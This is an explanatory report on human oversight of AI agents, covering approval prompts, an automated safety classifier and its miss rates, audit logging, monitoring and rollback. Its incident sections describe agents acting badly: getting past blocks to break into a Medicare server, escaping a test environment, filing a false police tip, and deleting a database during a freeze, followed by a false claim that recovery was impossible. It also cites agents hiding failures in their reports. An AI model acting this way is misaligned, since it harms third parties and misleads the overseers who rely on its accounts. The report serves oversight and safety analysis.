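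A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. If one action in 200 were dangerous (an invented figure), a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more informative. A plan describes the approach in ordinary language, and the user probably has an opinion about it. Many of the rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that people push back when they can understand what they are being asked to approve.

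By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

To measure how often people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped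 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the hastiest, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

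The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and a bad command couldn't harm them. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer protecting her own code would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default.

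Another explanation is that the prompts often don't contain enough information for users to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). One of its examples is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, so even a well-rested expert couldn't judge it from its text. The illustrator's refund screen avoids the problem by showing her the two payments.

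Refusing can be frustrating too. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, it may be a mistake to design a product that stops asking after a hundred quick approvals.

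Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than tiredness. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its human operator is to take over. Someone who has let an agent work for an hour knows less about the state of the job than if she had done it herself, so the agent requests approval when she is least able to judge the request. They argue that over months she may also lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

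Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. The distinction seems fair, but much of their evidence on lost skill comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation. The evidence from Anthropic's testers can't show a lasting loss of ability either, because it covers only a decline within one session.

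### Approving less and interrupting more

In Anthropic's autonomy study, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced one form of supervision with another, so switching off approval prompts may be less reckless than it looks.

The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.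 They suggest that experienced users were checking whether the work was going well but might still have missed a risky command.

Watching an agent also works only if there is time to react. A user can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but she can't interrupt a deletion that takes effect as soon as the agent calls it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. So an operator who prefers to watch still needs an approval gate for the few actions she couldn't reverse.

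People also seem to be less involved in harder work. Across the companies that build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex and 73% overall. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The gap isn't surprising, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but it means that people review less of the agent's work on the tasks where it has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

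An agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These pauses are useful, but they can't replace an approval gate because they depend on the model asking when it should.

Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions, but its testers' results support the conclusion, as does common sense about the 45 invoicing prompts. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that requires approval for only a few consequential actions.

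### Letting software answer

If people approve nearly every request, software can answer most of them instead. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. It lets the agent read files and search without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Other actions, including most commands and anything that contacts an outside service, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

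The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead them. They check whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the user wanted the result it might bring. The agent receives the reason for each block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to a person. If nobody is available, the program stops.

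The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying, but it also lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full system blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. People also find consent hard to judge, because an instruction like "clean up the old files" can be understood in different ways.

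When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said the system was a large improvement for someone who had switched off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved each action.

Later results are better, though they come from different tests. The check missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail.

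Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

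The customer result from Gusto has a similar weakness. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the check is useful. But at the original false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a block (1 − 0.996^26). The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly false alarms, unless most of its sessions are very short.

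In independent tests by Wu and colleagues, harm still occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval. They used another company's model as the classifier, so the setup wasn't quite the product that customers get, and the tasks were far more hazardous than ordinary work. With their own system, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks. It runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed before anything becomes permanent, so the approver sees effects that the text of a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't reveal.

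The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with the new system, down from 57.4% without approval, mostly because it declined or paused more often. A sealed copy also can't show the full effect of actions that reach outside it, such as an email arriving in a client's inbox, so the illustrator's two gates would still be necessary.

The way an operator writes the rules for an automated check also affects how well it works. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on a set of invented agent actions, first with plain rules and then with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. The examples helped every model catch more violations. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, and real actions are messier than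 invented ones. But adding examples takes little effort, and a rule like "Ask before any refund, but not before correcting an unsent invoice" is easier to apply than "be careful with money".

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though testers in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice can still be right, because the testers were answering a stream of prompts about a project that wasn't theirs. An engineer who reviews one change to her company's database has time to read it and a strong reason to do so, but the study didn't measure how well such an engineer would do.

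### Whether a gate marks a production deployment

Having an approval gate no longer distinguishes production from hobbyist use, if it ever did. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. A student who installs Claude Code for a weekend project therefore gets an automated gate without choosing one. Teams at the software company Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro use the same mode as their production default.

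Those two companies have engineers review finished code changes rather than answer every prompt, as a beginner might. Their agents work without step-by-step approval, sometimes overnight. A Reddit user independently arrived at a similar rule, "nothing sends without a human", so anyone can place the human gate well. But the quarter of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts switched off can't all have been hobby projects, so plenty of professional developers have worked without a well-placed gate.

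Organisations have an advantage in keeping reviewers attentive, because they can ask someone other than the agent's user to approve its actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approval. The illustrator can't arrange this on her own, because she wants the invoices to go out and only she can approve them. On a busy evening, every minute of checking also delays her dinner. A company can give the job to a colleague whose deadlines don't depend on the decision, and can rotate reviewers before they tire.

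A firm can also test whether the gate works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. The firm could slip a fake refund into the queue once a month and offer a break or more training to any reviewer who misses it. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the fakes without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

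None of this happens automatically in production. A developer who approves her own agent's changes an hour before a release has the same conflict of interest as the illustrator, and more customers are exposed to the result. Her company has the means to give her a second reviewer, but an organisation chart won't show whether it has done so.

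## Monitoring and audit records

An approval gate covers only the actions that someone has put behind it. The illustrator has one for her monthly batch of emails, but suppose she gets tired of approving answers to routine questions and lets her agent send those by itself. A stranger posing as a client's new accountant then emails to ask for her current client list, and the agent sends it. The month's invoices still go out on time, so she has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

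### Logs, audit records, alerts and monitoring

How soon an operator finds out about a problem with her agent, and how much she can learn about it, depends on what she has set up. People often use "monitoring" or "observability" for four different things. A log is a list of events that software records as they happen. An audit record is a fuller account of what the agent did, with what access and on whose authority. An alert is a message that software sends when an event matches a rule. Monitoring means watching closely enough to notice trouble and respond, so it needs someone who is available and able to stop the agent.

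| What she has | What it reveals about the email | When |
|---|---|---|
| A log | A message with an attachment went to a new address | Whenever she looks, perhaps after a client complains |
| An audit record | Also the fake accountant's request, the login the agent used and her rule that replies need no approval | Whenever she looks |
| An alert | An attachment went to an address outside her client list | At 2.10, though she may not read it until the evening |
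| Monitoring with someone able to respond | The same as the alert, plus whatever that person finds on checking | Within minutes, perhaps before the next email |

None of these can recall the email. Monitoring is most useful when harm builds up over time, as it would if the stranger had also asked for a copy of every future invoice.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, similarly separates live monitoring, alerts, logging and a way to stop the agent in its advice on agents. Small operators can easily overlook the need for a way to stop the agent. If the illustrator can only switch the agent off from her desk, an alert on her phone won't help much when she's out.

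Alerts also depend on someone having anticipated the problem. A rule that flags unfamiliar addresses would catch the fake accountant, but it wouldn't catch the agent sending one client's invoice to another. If one routine reply a day goes to a new address, the rule will also produce about 365 alerts a year, nearly all of them harmless, and she will probably start dismissing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem at the company, where human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

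### What an audit record needs

To explain the email a month later, the illustrator's record would need:

- the action, including the recipient, the attachment and whether the message went out
- the access the agent used, such as a particular login or key
- who authorised the action, either directly or through a standing rule
- the material that prompted it
- storage that the agent can't alter

The details of the action should come from the mail service, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Even an accurate summary can be useless, as "Answered six client questions" would be for the illustrator's Tuesday.

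If an agent uses its owner's login, the mail service will list the owner as the sender of the agent's messages too, and she may not be able to tell which ones she wrote. A separate login for the agent solves this, and she can cancel that login without locking herself out.

An agent's authorisation often comes from a rule that someone set weeks earlier, so the record should include the rule and its date. If a person approved the action, the record should also include what they saw on screen. The chain of authorisation gets longer when one agent hands work to another. Langfuse (2024), which makes software for recording agents' runs, describes filing each subordinate agent's work under the agent that assigned it, so that a reader can follow the delegation.

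The prompting material is probably the easiest part to leave out. Langfuse points out that two runs with the same request can diverge purely because the agent had different documents, instructions or memories. If the record left out the fake accountant's message, the illustrator would see that her agent sent out a client list but not why, and she might fix the wrong thing. But storing this material puts her clients' correspondence in the record, so she has to protect the record as carefully as her mailbox.

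An agent that can run any command on a computer can delete a log kept there, either deliberately or while cleaning up files. It is safer to copy each entry to a separate service, using a key that can add entries but not change or remove them. The operator can test this by trying to delete an entry with the agent's login.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft. The researchers hadn't planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The five who worked elsewhere described similar experiences, though the findings may still reflect one company's habits.

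The paper describes four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out an approach with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result afterwards.

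The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions.

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. Developers noticed problems from rough signs, such as a run taking unusually long. When one developer corrected an agent mid-run, it didn't recover, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

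The researchers suspect that people didn't watch the agent because their tasks were small, so it finished quickly and they could check the results afterwards. That is plausible, but a study of small tasks is a poor guide to agents that work for hours.

Skipping real-time monitoring also matters less when an agent writes code than when it sends email. Code usually sits in a project until a developer decides to use it, so a review after the run can still serve as an approval gate before anyone relies on the result. But by the time anyone reviews the run, an email has already arrived, and any command the agent ran while writing code has already taken effect.

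Developers discussed reviewing an agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight, but they took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one suggested that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee the tests. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed.

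Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much agents produce. But a plan, test result or summary can look fine even when the agent did something it shouldn't have, so a careful reviewer still needs a record of the agent's actions. For example, "Answer routine client questions" is a good plan whatever the agent does to carry it out, and a program can pass every test even if the agent searched a folder of passwords to finish it.

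Developers held prototypes to a looser standard. Nobody checks such work closely, so a log may be the only evidence of what the agent accessed or changed.

### Whether production teams keep better records

*State of Agent Engineering* is a survey by LangChain, which sells software for building agents and recording their runs. It found that 89% of organisations had some form of observability and 62% had detailed tracing, which lets them inspect each step and tool call. Among respondents with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%.

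These numbers understate the difference between teams with and without agents in production, because the overall figures include the production teams. If half the respondents had agents in production (a hypothetical share), the figures for the other half would be 84% and 52.5%.

Production teams seem to keep more detailed records, but more than a quarter of them had no full tracing. The true share may be higher, since people who answer a tracing vendor's survey are probably more interested in tracing than most. The percentages also show only that teams had the tools, not that anyone read the output or could have stopped an agent. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* compares the 89% with the 52.4% who tested agents on cases with known answers, and calls this a "ship and watch" mentality, though "watch" may overstate what the teams did.

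Another vendor's survey, Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), found that 63% of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation within a year. Among regulated enterprises, 42% planned to add features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. These are only plans, but the gap suggests that regulation encourages oversight in a way that running agents in production may not.

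### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. When it had trouble finding the answer, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files there. The portal holds only aggregate data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

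On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the statement, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August. It had begun reviewing earlier runs after its models broke out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

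Documents released by the Australian government give more exact dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, although the stored runs contained enough detail to reveal it.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of the breach only from OpenAI. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. If those blocks set off an alert, nobody seems to have acted on it. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

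OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI's account changed even after a month of it. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An affected organisation therefore needs access to the underlying record as well as a summary. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence.

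The government also had nobody ready to respond to OpenAI's email alert, which went to a mailbox for public tip-offs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked the mailbox once a day and often found hoaxes there. They saw OpenAI's message after nearly 36 hours and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and said its current systems would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review. Full monitoring includes alerting people who are expected to act. But OpenAI was judging the new system against an incident it already knew about, which is easier than detecting a new one.

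### The false police tip

At 11.27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

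According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. An alert triggered only by forbidden actions might therefore have missed the false tip.

A Philadelphia crime website flagged a false tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam, so it never reached investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. The police had a log, but presumably no way of telling that an AI model had written the entry.

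CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes a police statement that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that a White House statement also put Anthropic's discovery of this group of incidents in late September.

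Anthropic could have found the tip much earlier. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company was reviewing stored transcripts in July, after a disclosure by OpenAI on the 21st, three days after the tip. But the review started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access and only later extended to tests on real websites, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The amount of material was also enormous, since the search behind the four cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

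Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can reveal repeated behavior, but it is a poor way to find a single bad action. If a company reviewed 1% of its transcripts, for example, it would have a 1% chance of reviewing any particular one.

In August, Anthropic introduced a real-time check that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also looks for unexpected internet access. It probably wouldn't have caught the police tip, because the model was supposed to be using real websites. After finding the tip and similar cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limits what the model can reach and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

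The transcript helped to explain the tip, which alone would have looked like a deliberate lie. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view.

### Detection delay and disclosure delay

Detection delay is the time between the agent's action and its operator noticing it. Disclosure delay is the time between the operator noticing the action and telling whoever it affected. The dates below are local to each incident.

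| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company noticed | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Detection delay | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Disclosure delay | At least 29 days | 9 days |

During a detection delay, the operator has no reason to stop what caused the incident. Anthropic didn't stop the testing process behind the police tip until it discovered the tip ten weeks later. During a disclosure delay, the affected organisation can't protect itself. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server and the agency responsible for the server did not.

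The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but almost all of that delay was in detecting it. On the day Anthropic published its report, American officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Even notification immediately after detection would have cut only nine of the 81 days in Philadelphia, compared with at least 29 of the 83 in Australia.

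Long detection delays are also a reason for operators to keep their records longer. If either company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

A small operator can sometimes detect a problem faster than a large laboratory. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, while the illustrator's agent might send ten messages a day. If she reads its sent folder every evening, which requires only her mail program, she will find the email to the fake accountant within hours. But she has to keep reading, which is difficult after six months in which the agent has done nothing wrong.

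## Rollback and recovery

Suppose the illustrator checks her sent folder that evening and finds the email that gave her client list to the fake accountant. She can change the rule that allowed the email, but the fake accountant still has the list. If the agent had instead overwritten the list with nonsense, she could have restored yesterday's copy in a few minutes.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier good state after an unwanted action. A backup is a copy of the data and is useful only once someone restores it successfully. A compensating action makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. For example, if the agent refunds the wrong client, the user can invoice that client for the money, but both payments stay on her bank statement and the client may be annoyed. A stop control, such as cancelling the agent's login, prevents further harm but doesn't repair harm already done.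 It can also create work, because the user then has to find out which of the month's 24 emails the agent had already sent.

### Which actions an operator can undo

An action is reversible if the operator can restore exactly what was there before. A file edit under version control is usually reversible, because the program keeps every saved version. An action is repairable if she can fix most of the damage at some cost. If the agent orders 500 sheets of paper instead of 50, she can return the extra sheets, but she pays the postage. An action is irreversible if nothing she does can restore the earlier situation, as when the agent leaks a secret.

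Rollback can't undo a leak because it only changes systems that the operator controls, and the leaked copy is on someone else's. If the illustrator restored her mailbox to its state that morning, she would lose the sent email, which is her evidence of the leak, but the stranger would still have the attachment. Replacing a leaked password would stop the stranger from using it again but wouldn't retrieve anything already taken, and she can't replace her clients' names and addresses at all.

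Some actions are reversible only for a while. *NaSh* (2025), which describes a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that online services offer an "undo" call to match each ordinary one. Some services could undo an action only within a time limit, some could undo the action but not the payment, and others couldn't undo it at all. Each response would include these limits. If one request set off several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain. For example, if an order could be cancelled for an hour but its delivery for only ten minutes, the user would have ten minutes to undo both. The scheme is still a proposal, and it depends on developers writing an undo routine for every service.

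An operator can get part of the benefit now by adding a delay. If the illustrator's mail program holds each message for an hour, she has that long to cancel it. But the email to the fake accountant went out at 2.10 and she reads her sent folder in the evening, so she would need a delay of several hours or an alert.

### How much is lost, and for how long

The recovery point is the moment to which an operator can restore the data. Anything recorded after that moment is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again.

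Suppose an online shop takes ten orders an hour, day and night. At 15:00 its agent deletes the database. The last backup is from 03:00, and restoring it takes four hours. If the staff notice immediately, the shop reopens at 19:00 with its data from 03:00. It has lost the records of 120 orders placed since the backup, and it couldn't take another 40 while it was down. Customers have already paid for the 120, so the staff have to rebuild those orders from payment records, which may well take longer than the restore.

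More frequent backups would save some orders, but only from the 120, and a faster restore would save some only from the 40. The table shows a few variations. The restore takes four hours unless stated otherwise.

| Arrangement | Newest usable copy | Data lost | Working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup, out of the agent's reach | 03:00 | 12 hours | 19:00 |
| The same, but nobody notices until 18:00 | 03:00 | 12 hours | 22:00 |
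| Hourly backup, out of the agent's reach | 14:30 | 30 minutes | 19:00 |
| Nightly backup that the agent's login can delete, and an old copy elsewhere | 20 days old | 20 days | 19:00 |
| Deletion that takes effect only after 48 hours | The live data | None | As soon as someone cancels the deletion |

In the fourth row, the shop backs up its data every night but still loses 20 days of it. An agent that can delete the database with an administrator's login can often delete the backups too, sometimes in the same action. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, warns in its documentation that wiping a storage volume deletes all of that volume's backups. It intends those backups for mistakes in the data, such as a bad edit, and recommends separate exports to guard against losing a whole volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups in a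 "vault" independent of the volume, so a customer can still restore them after the volume is gone. A vault protects the data from an agent only if the agent's login can't delete the backups in it.

Version history can disappear along with the files it protects, as it did for the developer whose agent followed the 614 pointers.

Backups also have to be kept for longer than the operator takes to notice a problem. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent had been corrupting records unnoticed for 72 days, which is how long Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, at most one monthly backup would predate the damage.

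### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building. He was using Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), when nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and according to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze and the warnings were only instructions, and the agent still had direct access to the live data. The development and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

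The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and LatestLY (2025) reproduces his post reporting that "the rollback did work". Fortune called the recovery manual, probably because he carried it out himself without the agent's help. According to SaaStr, the agent made the false statement because it couldn't consult Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack (2025) quotes that documentation as stating that a rollback covered the whole development environment, including database changes. The shared database exposed the live data to the agent, but it may also be why Lemkin could recover that data.

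Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. An agent's statement that data can't be recovered is a poor reason to stop trying to recover it, especially when the agent has just misjudged what it was allowed to delete.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company started giving each app separate databases for development and live use, improved its rollback tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separate databases were at first a beta feature and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. SaaStr welcomed most of this but pointed out that users still could not enforce a freeze.

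According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read the live database through a copy but can't change it directly, and users have seven days to ask Replit to restore a removed database. But if the agent deletes a column from the development database, the live database loses that column too when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

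Separating the databases has also made recovery less automatic. Replit's rollback no longer restores databases by default, and the live database needs a separate restore to a chosen point in time. Someone who uses rollback because it recovered Lemkin's data would get back the code but not the customers' records.

### How PocketOS got its data back

Crane wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the PocketOS deletion of Friday 24 April 2026, before anyone knew how it would end. His newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it so that the car-rental firms he serves could keep working, but renters were arriving that Saturday to collect vehicles and the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of his newer customers were still paying for accounts missing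 from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway, which hosted the data, still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers and that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. He didn't specify which copies the company used to restore the data. Either way, copies had survived, but Crane didn't know he could count on them and spent a weekend working as if they were gone.

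Crane and Railway disagree about the agent's access. Crane had created the token (a kind of key) to manage web addresses, and he complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make that option obvious.

Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. The same delay would have prevented the emergency, but the agent sent the delete command directly, and Railway carried out direct commands immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both methods, and it now delays deleting backups as well.

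Railway's chief executive replied to Crane in public soon after the deletion, but a hobbyist might not be as lucky. Ten days earlier, a user on Railway's Hobby plan had lost three months of live data when something overwrote a volume. The company's support bot replied that there were no snapshots beyond those a customer sets up (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). That conflicts with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups for everyone. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may normally reserve those backups for failures of its own equipment. In May, another Hobby customer, who had replaced a volume by accident, learned from support that backups are off until a user switches them on (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The same reply said that the 48-hour grace period applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one, a difference few people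 would think to check before an accident.

### Undo for agents

PocketOS got Friday's database back on Monday. The recovered data couldn't include anything entered over the weekend, so somebody presumably had to merge the two versions.

*EvoUndo* (2026) studies a version of this problem, in which an agent changes its own harness, the software around the model. In a test with 300 tasks, the system had to undo the first of two changes to the harness and keep the second, which was legitimate. Restoring a complete snapshot fails this test even if it reproduces the old state perfectly, because it also discards the later change. Anyone who discovers an agent's mistake after a week of good work has the same problem. EvoUndo instead has a language model write a recovery program for the change, but the reported rollback times exclude the time the model takes to write it.

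*Agentic Transaction* (2026) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. When a bank moves money between two accounts, the database records the withdrawal and the deposit together or not at all, so a crash halfway through can't make the money vanish. The paper applies this to a sequence of an agent's steps, which count as final only if the task meets its conditions at the end. Otherwise, the system rolls back the steps it can and compensates for the rest.

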